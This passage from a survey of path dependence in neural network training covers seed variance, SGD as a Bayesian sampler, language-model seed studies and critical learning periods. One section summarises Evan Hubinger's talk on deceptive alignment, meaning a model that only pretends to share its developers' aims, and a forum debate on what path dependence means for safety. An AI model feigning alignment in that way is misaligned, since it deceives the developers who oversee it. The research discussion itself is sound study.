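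Slower warm-up lowered the barriers, which suggests that step size also matters. If growth from negative curvature were the only cause, a slower warm-up should make little difference. When steps are very small, halving the learning rate makes a run follow almost the same path in twice as many steps, so the total growth stays about the same. Large steps may separate the runs by overshooting in steep directions, or small steps may help because they average over more batches. The existing warm-up experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

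## Whether different training paths end in the same function

One objection to the branching experiments is that two runs with a loss barrier between them may still have learned much the same function, since they share data and architecture. If so, their early separation matters little in practice.

This objection is hard to test directly. Two networks compute the same function only if they agree on every possible input, and researchers can only compare them on a sample. Two classifiers that each label 90 of 100 images correctly may get the same ten wrong or two entirely different sets of ten. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) therefore distinguishes between accuracy, churn (the share of inputs on which two models give different answers), and the confidence behind each answer. Studies of language models add two more measures.

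| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One run is better overall | The runs make different mistakes |
| Churn, or agreement between answers | The runs answer differently | They give the same answer with different confidence |
| Correlation between predicted probabilities | The runs find different words likely | One run is more confident than the other throughout |
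| Divergence between predicted probabilities | Any difference in the predictions | Which differences matter to a user |

None of these measures can detect a difference on a kind of input that the sample leaves out.

### Accuracy barely depends on the run

The best evidence that different training paths end in the same function comes from image classifiers. Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, earlier titled *Calibrated Chaos*) trained a ResNet-9 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes over the data, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

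To test whether the highest-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. Runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The reason is that the runs make nearly independent mistakes. One test image, for example, was classified correctly by 36.2% of runs and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. With independent mistakes, the variance of test accuracy is

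(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all n test images

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the accuracy of the runs would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. After four passes instead of 64, the estimate is 0.52, so early in training some runs really are better than others, and further training almost removes the gap.

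But the runs don't converge on one function. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each one is wrong, which here would be on about one test image in 18. Training longer doesn't seem to make them agree more. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), by Summers and Dinneen, reports about the same variance between runs whether training lasts 50 passes or 2,000. Jordan also reproduced their finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights is enough to cause the full amount of disagreement, although this depended on how long training lasted.

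Jordan connects the disagreement to calibration. Among images that 30% to 40% of runs call cats, 30% to 40% really are cats. For a task with two labels, calibration implies that the variance of test accuracy is about the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With 5% error and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. The formula fitted 511 two-label versions of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. So some spread in test scores is unavoidable when runs are calibrated, and it doesn't mean that some seeds produce better models.

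### Whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler

A stronger claim is that the training path has no systematic influence on which function a network learns. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing SGD with a procedure that has no training path. The procedure would draw all of a network's weights at random, discard the network unless it fit every training example, and repeat this many times. Some functions would turn up far more often than others because many more weight settings produce them. These frequencies form the Bayesian posterior. If SGD finds each function about as often as this procedure does, one can predict the outcome from the architecture and the data without following the training steps.

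Almost no random draw would fit a real dataset, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of what very wide random networks compute. In the main experiment, they trained about a million small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained each network until it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched.

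There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the SGD runs. The same few accounted for 90% of the posterior, and a function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. Results were broadly similar for other small networks, datasets and optimisers, including Adam. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards functions that generalise well is mostly present before training starts. They also found smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size.

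The experiment averages over random starts, so it can't show that an individual run's result is independent of its start. In the two-valley example, half of all random starts lead to −1 and half to +1, as they would if the valley were chosen at random, but the sign of the starting weight determines every outcome. Agreement with the posterior is therefore evidence that the training path doesn't systematically bias SGD toward some functions, but early steps could still determine which of the likely functions a given run reaches. Two networks that agree on 100 ordinary digits may also differ on other images.

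Two earlier papers give theoretical reasons to expect Bayesian behaviour, under restrictive conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with suitable settings, SGD with a constant learning rate approximately samples the posterior around an optimum, but the result doesn't cover how a run chooses between optima. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) addresses that choice. If gradient noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, SGD at the right noise level would sample the whole posterior. In a real run, the noise differs between directions, and training may end long before SGD has time to move between optima.

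### Language models go through the same phases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints of language models, with sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Besides transformers, the standard architecture, they included two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to particular words in ordinary web sentences that were not in the training data, then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple heuristics:

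- how common the word is
- how often it follows the preceding one to four words in the training data (its n-gram probability)
- how close its meaning is to that of the words before it

Together the heuristics explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. All the models also went through the same phases. Their predictions first tracked how common each word was, then how often it followed the previous word, then longer and longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues trained a set of 18 models themselves, with six seeds for each of three architectures. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of these 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Among all the models, one checkpoint of one GPT-2 run was an exception.

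This is strong evidence that the training path has little effect on the broad course of learning, but weaker evidence about the finished function. The 18 models trained for only 4,000 steps, and 98% is the highest figure, not the typical one. A correlation over tens of thousands of ordinary words also mostly reflects what any competent model must learn. Two models might differ on only a handful of those words if one knows an obscure fact and the other doesn't.

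Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out another weakness of correlations. Two models that both predict words purely by frequency, one more confidently than the other, would have a correlation close to 1. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. If p and q are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word, it is

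the sum of p × log(p/q) over all words

and it is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose one model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, while another gives them 50% each. The divergence from the first to the second is about 0.37.

Fehlauer and colleagues applied this to five seeds of each Pythia size up to 410 million weights.

| Training steps | What happens between seeds |
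|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All the models give every word about the same probability, so they hardly differ |
| 16 to 256 | They grow more alike as they learn how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They move sharply apart as they start to use context |
| After 2,000 | The larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models got better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. They ended close together on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but further apart on rare words than before training. Most of the sharp changes fall within the learning-rate warm-up, which Fehlauer and colleagues say may affect the pattern. Their sample also had only 4,662 tokens.

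### Similar scores, different answers

The same Pythia runs give different answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* measures agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. With chance agreement of 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 62% of questions. The high early agreement may only mean that all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

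Accuracy, by contrast, was similar across nearly all seeds at a given model size. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights and sudden spikes in the training loss. The suite contains no larger models trained with several seeds, so we can't tell whether such failures become more common with size.

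Later studies also find stable averages with less stable details:

- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds of a model with three billion weights. The average benchmark score ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, but scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. The estimated benefit of an extra early training stage on that test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experimenter with one seed could have got even its sign wrong.
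- *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) scores three seeds from 0 to 1 on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.16 or more.
- In *Physics of Language Models*, where benchmark accuracy varied so much between seeds, the loss on Wikipedia text and the scores on one benchmark were relatively stable.

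The average score across runs can also be one that no single run gets. If 30% of runs solve a task perfectly and the rest always fail, the average is 30%. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found splits like this in tasks such as question answering and grammatical generalisation. The share of runs that succeed rises gradually as models get larger, but comparing single runs may suggest a sudden breakthrough at a certain size.

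*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links the split in Pythia models to whether a run has learned certain attention patterns, which determine what earlier words the model uses to make a prediction. The patterns appear abruptly and at different times in different runs, so some differences between seeds may be delays. A run that fails at the last checkpoint might have succeeded with more training, and comparing finished models can't rule this out.

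Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small language model. Studies of individual features usually find less agreement, partly because the methods used to find features are themselves inconsistent. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a result by Paulo and Belrose in which runs of a common feature-finding method with different seeds on identical data shared only about 30% of their features.

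### Unusual inputs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen give the classic example of models that score similarly on a standard test but behave differently on other inputs. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

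On new sentence pairs like those in the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This shortcut fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, where the subject and object are swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

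The training data rarely penalise this shortcut, so a model that uses it can have nearly the same loss as one that attends to word order, just as the two solutions in the two-weight example agree on the training point. Results were reasonably consistent across runs on five of the six main HANS categories, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal differences between them.

These differences in behaviour also match the loss barriers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models first by their scores on the word-overlap examples and then by linear mode connectivity, and got essentially the same groups. In this case, the basin a run reached did matter for the model's behaviour, but the standard test showed almost no difference.

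Jordan found a milder version of the same effect in image classifiers. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With the larger deviation, a group of 50 runs will typically include two that differ by more than a point. Jordan doesn't know why the variation grows when the test data differ from the training data.

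Fine-tuning can also be unstable enough to produce large differences between runs on ordinary inputs. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), scores for human-like cognitive biases varied somewhat more between fine-tuning seeds than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Models trained with some seeds showed almost none of a particular bias, while others showed a lot.

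### What follows if path dependence is high or low

The question matters to people who want to influence how an AI system turns out. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers how likely training is to produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Because researchers understand little about which solutions training favours, he analyses the problem twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low.

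*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, sets out what would follow more generally. The argument for the high case runs roughly as follows:

1. Small changes to training can substantially change how the finished model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.
2. This happens because what a network learns first affects what it learns next. Once one feature does a job well, there is little gradient left to build a rival that does the same job.
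3. Early structures therefore tend to survive, so a test of a half-trained model tells developers something about the finished one.
4. For the same reason, an early intervention, such as training against dishonest answers, can have a lasting effect.

High path dependence also creates problems. Two laboratories with slightly different training recipes might get models with different aims, so a safe recipe would have to be copied exactly. And nobody could predict the result just by working out which solution is simplest, because training might never reach that solution.

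If path dependence is low, many training paths lead to the same solution. A better mechanism that forms late in training may replace whatever came before, including any safety property the developers had checked for, which makes early tests and interventions much less useful. But laboratories that train in similar ways should get similar models. Developers could also try to design a training method that favours a particular kind of solution without following every stage of learning, and the Bayesian-sampler result would help them do this.

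The case for high path dependence is weakest in the steps from its first premise to its last two, because outcomes can differ between runs without being predictable halfway through. In *PolyPythias*, statistics of the weights showed the two outlier runs departing from the usual course long before their scores fell. But predicting final performance reliably required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

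Early training can be sensitive to small changes and still be hard to control. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight can send a run to another basin, so random noise could also override the effect of a deliberate early change. Such a change will be useful only if it pushes most runs towards the same behaviour.

The post treats variation between runs, survival of early structures and sensitivity to interventions as separate properties. It hypothesizes that they tend to occur together, but its authors are mostly agnostic about which case is closer to the truth.

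### Replies to the argument

Several commenters objected to asking whether the world as a whole has high or low path dependence, because some training processes may be highly path dependent and others not, and developers could choose between them. One commenter added that low path dependence is very hard to prove, because it would require showing that two models behave alike on practically all inputs.

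One writer was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. In reply, a commenter described a small network that learned to separate two groups of points. Penalizing the size of its weights for only the first 100 steps led to a different boundary from that of a network trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. This can happen even when training results replicate well. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same solution, a simple deliberate change might still lead to the rare one.

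The first commenter accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters among runs trained normally. So the commenters disagreed mainly about which training paths to count. The example also changes the loss for the first 100 steps, which is a bigger change than altering the starting weights, the data order or the schedule.

One commenter took a third view, that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. The commenter cited the BERT experiment by McCoy and colleagues, and the later seed studies also fit this view. Induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, form at about the same point in training across many model sizes, which is some evidence against path dependence in internal structure. Their timing seems to depend on how the model encodes word positions, however.

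One objection is that theory about plain SGD may not apply to large systems, which use AdamW with weight decay. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by including Adam in their experiments, but they tested only small networks.

The last objection concerns reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. An early habit can therefore change what the model sees later and reinforce itself. One commenter expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. The seed studies described here can't test that, because their models all trained on data fixed in advance.

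## Early training conditions whose effects later training does not undo

Tiny perturbations early in training can change which solution a run reaches, but they rarely change its accuracy much. A larger, more systematic change, such as poor data or an unusual learning rate at the start, could push every run in the same direction. Long training under good conditions may or may not bring the network to the accuracy it would otherwise have reached.

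### Blurred images at the start of training

In biology, a critical period is a stage of early life when a temporary problem with the senses causes permanent harm. A child born with a cataract in one eye, for example, may never see well with that eye, even if a surgeon removes the cataract years later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same pattern in an image classifier. They blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained networks on the blurred photographs for different numbers of passes over the data, then trained every network on clean ones for another 160 passes.

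If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher, in the worst case about three times that of a network that had never seen blurred images. Achille and colleagues then limited the blur to 40 passes and varied when it began. It did the most harm when it began at around pass 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or no harm when it began much later.

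Other defects had different effects:

| Defect during the first passes | Lasting damage |
|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | Severe |
| Random noise instead of photographs | Some, but less than from blur |
| Photographs turned upside down | Almost none |
| Category names swapped around | Almost none |

An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, and the network can correct swapped labels by changing only its last layer. Blurring removes fine detail, so the network builds features that ignore it. Noise does less harm than blur, which is surprising because noise contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images are worse because they lead the network to learn, wrongly, that pictures have no fine structure. So the damage depends on what the network learned from the early data, not only on how much useful training it missed.

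The pattern also appeared in a ResNet, in a network without convolutions that classified handwritten digits, and in networks trained with Adam. The effect was larger in deeper networks. Stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and its end more gradual.

### An explanation based on information in the weights

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. If a small change δ to the weights alters the predictions, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is proportional to δ·Fδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they tracked its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. This equals the average of

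‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

over the training images x, with each label y drawn at random from the network's own predictions.

The trace of the Fisher information matrix rose steeply at the start of training and fell once accuracy began to level off. The damage from a 40-pass blur followed much the same curve, depending on when the blur began. Achille and colleagues also found that in a network trained on clean photographs, most of the information was in the middle layers. After 100 blurred passes, it was in the top layers, and it largely stayed there after the switch to clean photographs. When the blur ended sooner, some of the information moved back. They call the ability to move information between layers "information plasticity" and propose that the critical period ends when a network loses it.

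Many filters in a network's first layer normally respond to fine detail. After the network trained on blurred images for a long initial period, these filters responded only to smooth, large-scale patterns, and later training on sharp images did not change this.

The match between the two curves is weaker evidence for the explanation, because many quantities rise and fall early in training and Achille and colleagues fitted one curve to the other with three free parameters. The layer comparison describes the damage more specifically, but it doesn't show whether the fall in Fisher information causes the loss of flexibility.

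Final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer, which suggests a range of partly damaged solutions. If the blur simply sent the network into one bad valley, the network should either end there and do badly or escape completely.

### How much of the damage comes from the learning rate

The clean phases in the blur experiment had equal numbers of passes but different learning rates. The rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per pass. After 60 blurred passes it had fallen to about 16% of its starting value, so the learning rates over the next 160 passes added up to only about 16% of the total for a network trained on clean photographs from the start. When the curvature is fixed and positive, this total determines how far training shrinks an old difference. Clean photographs could therefore change a network less when they were introduced later.

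Achille and colleagues found a critical period even with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't be the whole explanation. But the constant rate was 0.001, 2% of the usual starting rate, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would recover at a high rate.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) tested this by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the defect ended, which greatly reduced the damage but didn't remove it. The reset completely closed the gap in a related experiment on warm-starting, in which a network trains on part of the data before getting all of it. Restarting at higher learning rates led to better recovery, while restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 passes widened the gap.

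*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that, with some schedules, the warm-starting gap closed only if the second phase reached a higher learning rate than the first. Restarting at ten times the initial rate gave the smallest gaps.

Later results show that additional training at a high learning rate can repair some of the damage. Achille and colleagues had not tried this when they wrote that no amount of additional training could overcome the damage, so their claim was too strong. A critical period therefore depends partly on the learning-rate schedule, although the damage that remained after the reset suggests that something else contributes too.

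### Two pathways that share one target

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed most of the possible causes of critical periods by studying a simpler kind of network. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can compute only linear functions. Its loss is still not convex in the weights, because the layers' matrices are multiplied together. Critical periods appeared in these networks even though the learning rate was constant.

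The simplest version has two pathways whose outputs add up. Each pathway has two layers with the same weight w, so its strength is u = w². The target for the total strength is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − u₁ − u₂)². With very small steps, the strength of each pathway grows at the rate

2u(1 − u₁ − u₂)

The bracketed term is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways. Both therefore always grow at the same percentage rate, and the ratio between them never changes. If both start at 0.01, both end at 0.5.

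Now suppose the second pathway can't learn at first. Its strength stays at 0.01 while the first pathway's grows to 0.99. The total is then 1 and the error is 0, so even once the second pathway can learn, the strengths stay at 0.99 and 0.01 however long training continues.

A late block has much less effect. If both pathways have already reached 0.5, the error is 0, so freezing one of them changes nothing. Kleinman and colleagues used this kind of block, in which the frozen pathway's output still counts toward the total. A harsher block would also remove that output, and the first pathway would grow from 0.5 to 1 to compensate. When the second pathway's 0.5 returned, the total would be 1.5, and both strengths would shrink by the same percentage to about 0.67 and 0.33. That is a ratio of 2 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 for the early block.

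The product formula explains the difference. When both strengths are near zero, the loss has negative curvature, and early differences grow. Once the strengths add up to 1, the loss is flat along the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, so training preserves whatever split it has reached.

### Why depth strengthens the effect

If each pathway has D layers with equal weights, its strength grows at the rate

D·u^(2 − 2/D)·(1 − u₁ − u₂)

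With one layer, the exponent is 0 and both pathways grow by equal amounts. With two layers, they grow by equal percentages. With three or more, the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage, so a small lead keeps widening. The table shows this for a very short block, in which both pathways start at 0.01 and the second can start learning as soon as the first reaches 0.02.

| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of the first | Final strength of the second |
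|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Kleinman and colleagues saw the same trend in simulations of networks with up to 13 layers, where a block of fixed length early in training made deeper networks more one-sided than shallower ones.

They also simulated networks with several features to learn, which learned the strongest features first. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the networks had not yet learned. A network may therefore have a separate critical period for each feature, which ends when it learns that feature.

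In another simulation, Kleinman and colleagues blocked the second pathway for the first 200 passes and permanently removed one feature from the first pathway. After the block, the second pathway learned only that feature, so the early block had evidently not damaged its ability to learn. It did not learn the others because the first pathway had already removed the error that would have driven the learning. This differs from a general loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new.

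### When later data can erase the early phase

Blocking a pathway changes how a linear network divides its work, but not the function it ends up computing. To study errors on new data, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, where a network must fill in the missing entries of a table. The table had 10,000 entries, and the network usually trained on 2,000 of them. The table had low rank, which means that it was the sum of a few simple patterns (five for a rank-5 table).

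The networks trained first on a rank-10 table and then for 30,000 steps on a rank-5 table. Those that switched within about the first 10,000 steps found a solution with few patterns and predicted the missing entries well. Those that switched later had already learned many of the first table's patterns and kept too many of them. They still fitted the given entries but made larger errors on the missing ones. Starting with a simpler, rank-2 table did not cause this problem.

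When the networks saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries instead of 2,000, the damage disappeared. With 4,000 entries, they ended with exactly five patterns no matter when they switched. As in the two-weight example, the early phase influences which solution the network reaches when the later data leave many possible, but enough later data can remove that influence.

The early phase again harmed deeper networks more. It did not harm a one-layer network, but only because that network filled in the missing entries badly under any conditions.

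### The learning rate and the order of learning

An early learning rate can have a lasting effect for the same reason that a blocked pathway can. Li and colleagues, who added a memorisable patch to photographs, also proved a theorem about when this happens in data with two kinds of pattern. The first kind is noisy, so a network needs many examples to learn it well, but a straight boundary separates the two classes. The second kind has only a few distinct forms, so it is easy to memorise, but it requires a curved or bent boundary.

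In a simplified version of their argument, 200 of every 1,000 examples contain only the noisy pattern, 200 contain only the memorisable one, and 600 contain both.

- With a high initial learning rate, the updates are too noisy for the network to hold on to the memorisable pattern. It therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from 800 examples. When the rate falls, it learns the memorisable pattern from the 200 examples that contain nothing else.
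- With a low initial rate, the network memorises the second pattern almost at once. The 600 mixed examples then have little loss left, so it has to learn the noisy pattern from only 200 examples.

In the patch experiment, about 20% of the images were ordinary photographs, 16% showed only the patch and 64% had both. A network trained on these images with a low initial learning rate scored 70% on clean photographs, compared with about 83% for a low-rate network trained on the full set of ordinary photographs. The patch had apparently kept the first network from learning much from the photographs that contained it.

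Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the signals inside the network and reducing it later could replace a high initial learning rate. On ordinary photographs, this raised the accuracy of a network trained at a low learning rate by 4.72 percentage points. Part of the benefit of a high initial rate therefore seems to come from the noise in the updates.

The low-rate networks kept a low rate until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high rate later in training would have repaired the damage. The reset experiments with blurred images suggest that it might have repaired some of it.

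### The break-even point

The early learning rate may also influence what kind of region of the loss surface a run enters. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) studied the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. This curvature usually increases at the start of training. Once it exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the run leaves the sharply curved region instead of moving further into it. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the point where this instability begins the break-even point. With small batches, gradient noise makes training unstable at a lower curvature.

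Their model predicts that a higher learning rate keeps the run in less steeply curved regions. In a small image classifier, the curvature peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, close to the 20 and 200 given by the simple formula 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The variation in gradients between examples, measured along the direction where it was largest, peaked at 0.68 with the higher rate and 3.30 with the lower. On CIFAR-10, both curvature and gradient noise peaked early, when the network classified about 60% of its training images correctly.

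Jastrzębski and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained larger image networks and fine-tuned BERT. But most of these comparisons varied the learning rate for the whole run, so they don't isolate the effect of the early rate. The researchers' model is also a reason for caution. It assumes that curvature keeps rising unless training becomes unstable, so if the learning rate η falls later, the limit of 2/η rises and the curvature could increase again. The researchers left the effect on test accuracy to future work.

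### Weight decay that matters mainly at the start

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, varied the timing of regularisation, a general term for methods that help a network do well on new data. They tested weight decay and data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the training pictures. Their image classifiers trained for 200 passes, and they ran three experiments for each method:

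1. When they switched weight decay off after about 100 passes, the final accuracy was as good as with weight decay throughout.
2. When they switched it on only after 50 passes, the test error of a ResNet-18 rose from 5% to 7%.
3. When they applied it for only 50 passes, a window at the start was nearly as good as the whole run, while later windows did less.

In the second experiment, one run used weight decay from the start and another added it at pass 50, so both minimised the same loss for the last 150 passes. If that loss were convex, they would approach the same solution. The difference in test error is therefore clear evidence that the outcome depends on the training path, in this case on when weight decay began.

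The learning rate complicates the interpretation here as well, since early weight decay may matter more partly because there is more of it. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per pass, and weight decay weakened with it. About 78% of the total weight decay came in the first 50 passes and 95% in the first 100, so a network that got weight decay from pass 50 onwards received about 22% of the usual total.

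Golatkar and colleagues found similar results with a learning rate that fell in steps, but such a schedule also applies most of the weight decay early. A constant rate would have separated the two explanations, but the network did not converge with one. They did find that switching on weight decay late noticeably changed the size of the weights without improving accuracy, so late weight decay was not simply too weak to have any effect.

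No single early window applies to every training method. Data augmentation had a much weaker critical period. In the third experiment, using it for 50 passes helped by about the same amount at any point in training. In networks without normalisation layers, the middle of training mattered most.

*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) uses the idea of a critical period to save computation. It identifies the period by tracking how far the weights in each layer have turned away from their starting direction, and applies computationally intensive methods such as augmentation only during that period. This cut the computation needed for training by up to a factor of 2.5, with little loss of accuracy. The result supports limiting augmentation to part of a run, but if the timing of augmentation hardly matters, as Golatkar and colleagues found, a window of the same length elsewhere in the run might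 work as well.

### Language models trained on one corpus after another

Developers often train language models on general text first and add more code and mathematics later. If early data impair later learning, this order could affect how well a model learns the code and mathematics. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested this with models of 100 million, 500 million and one billion weights. Some models spent the first half of training on English, and others spent it on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, both groups trained on the same mixture, with three-quarters of the batches from English and one quarter from the other corpus.

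At all three sizes, the models that trained on another corpus first ended with a higher loss on English. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up and there was no weight decay, so neither a falling rate nor the timing of weight decay can explain the gap. Harwani and Zheng call the effect primacy bias.

One proposed explanation for these lasting effects is limited capacity. A small network may assign most of its hidden units to the early data and later struggle to reuse them, while a larger network has spare units. An experiment tested this by training image networks of different sizes for 30,000 steps on pictures with random labels, then for 120,000 steps mostly on correctly labelled pictures, and comparing them with networks that had correct labels from the start. The small networks trained first on random labels ended with a clear disadvantage, but the gap almost vanished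 in sufficiently large networks.

The units that responded most strongly in each phase also overlapped more in small networks than in large ones, as the capacity account predicts. This trend partly reversed when Harwani and Zheng narrowed the count to only the most active units. By the end, even the small networks gave few of the random labels they had learned at first. An early phase can therefore impair later learning even after the network has lost most of what it learned in that phase.

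For the language models, however, a simpler explanation is that those that started with English also saw much more English in total. The table gives the batch counts for the one-billion-weight model, calculated from the training schedule. Its last row is for Exposure Therapy, a method Harwani and Zheng propose to reduce primacy bias. The method replaces a random 30% of all batches, from the start of training, with English text that the model would normally see later.

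| Training order | English batches | Batches from the other corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English first | 75,250 | 10,750 |
| Other corpus first | 32,250 | 53,750 |
| Other corpus first, with Exposure Therapy | about 48,400 | about 37,600 |

The English loss was lowest in the first row and highest in the second, with Exposure Therapy in between, as expected from the amounts of English. Harwani and Zheng also found that the loss on both corpora together was lowest for Exposure Therapy and generally highest when training started with English. The amounts of data could also explain this result, since Exposure Therapy gives the most even mixture and English-first training the least even.

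Harwani and Zheng report that each half of training was largely long enough for the models to converge. If so, extra English should make little difference. But the largest model was trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight over the whole run, while compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per weight, and a token is usually several bytes long. A model trained so briefly would normally keep improving with more English. A fair test of order would give both groups the same number of batches from each corpus and vary only the order of the batches.

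The language experiments also don't test the capacity account directly. Harwani and Zheng gave larger models more data and more steps, so a gap at all three sizes is compatible with that account but doesn't confirm it. Their evidence about hidden units comes only from the small image networks, where the long second phase makes the unequal amounts of data less of a problem.

Harwani and Zheng also reversed the order, training models on English first and the specialised text later. Exposure Therapy generally still helped the models learn the later text. When models with 100 million weights saw no English in the second half of training, however, it helped with German and Finnish but made little difference to their loss on code and mathematics. Harwani and Zheng suggest that code and mathematics have more in common with English than German and Finnish do, so models can reuse more of what they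 learned first. The effect of an early corpus may therefore depend on how closely it resembles the later text and on whether it keeps appearing in training.

### Artificial languages before natural ones

An early phase of training could also help. In pre-pretraining, a model first trains briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of correctly matched brackets, in the hope that it will then learn natural language faster. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues reported that a model with about a billion weights could need 33% fewer training tokens with this method, but that figure came from a single run.

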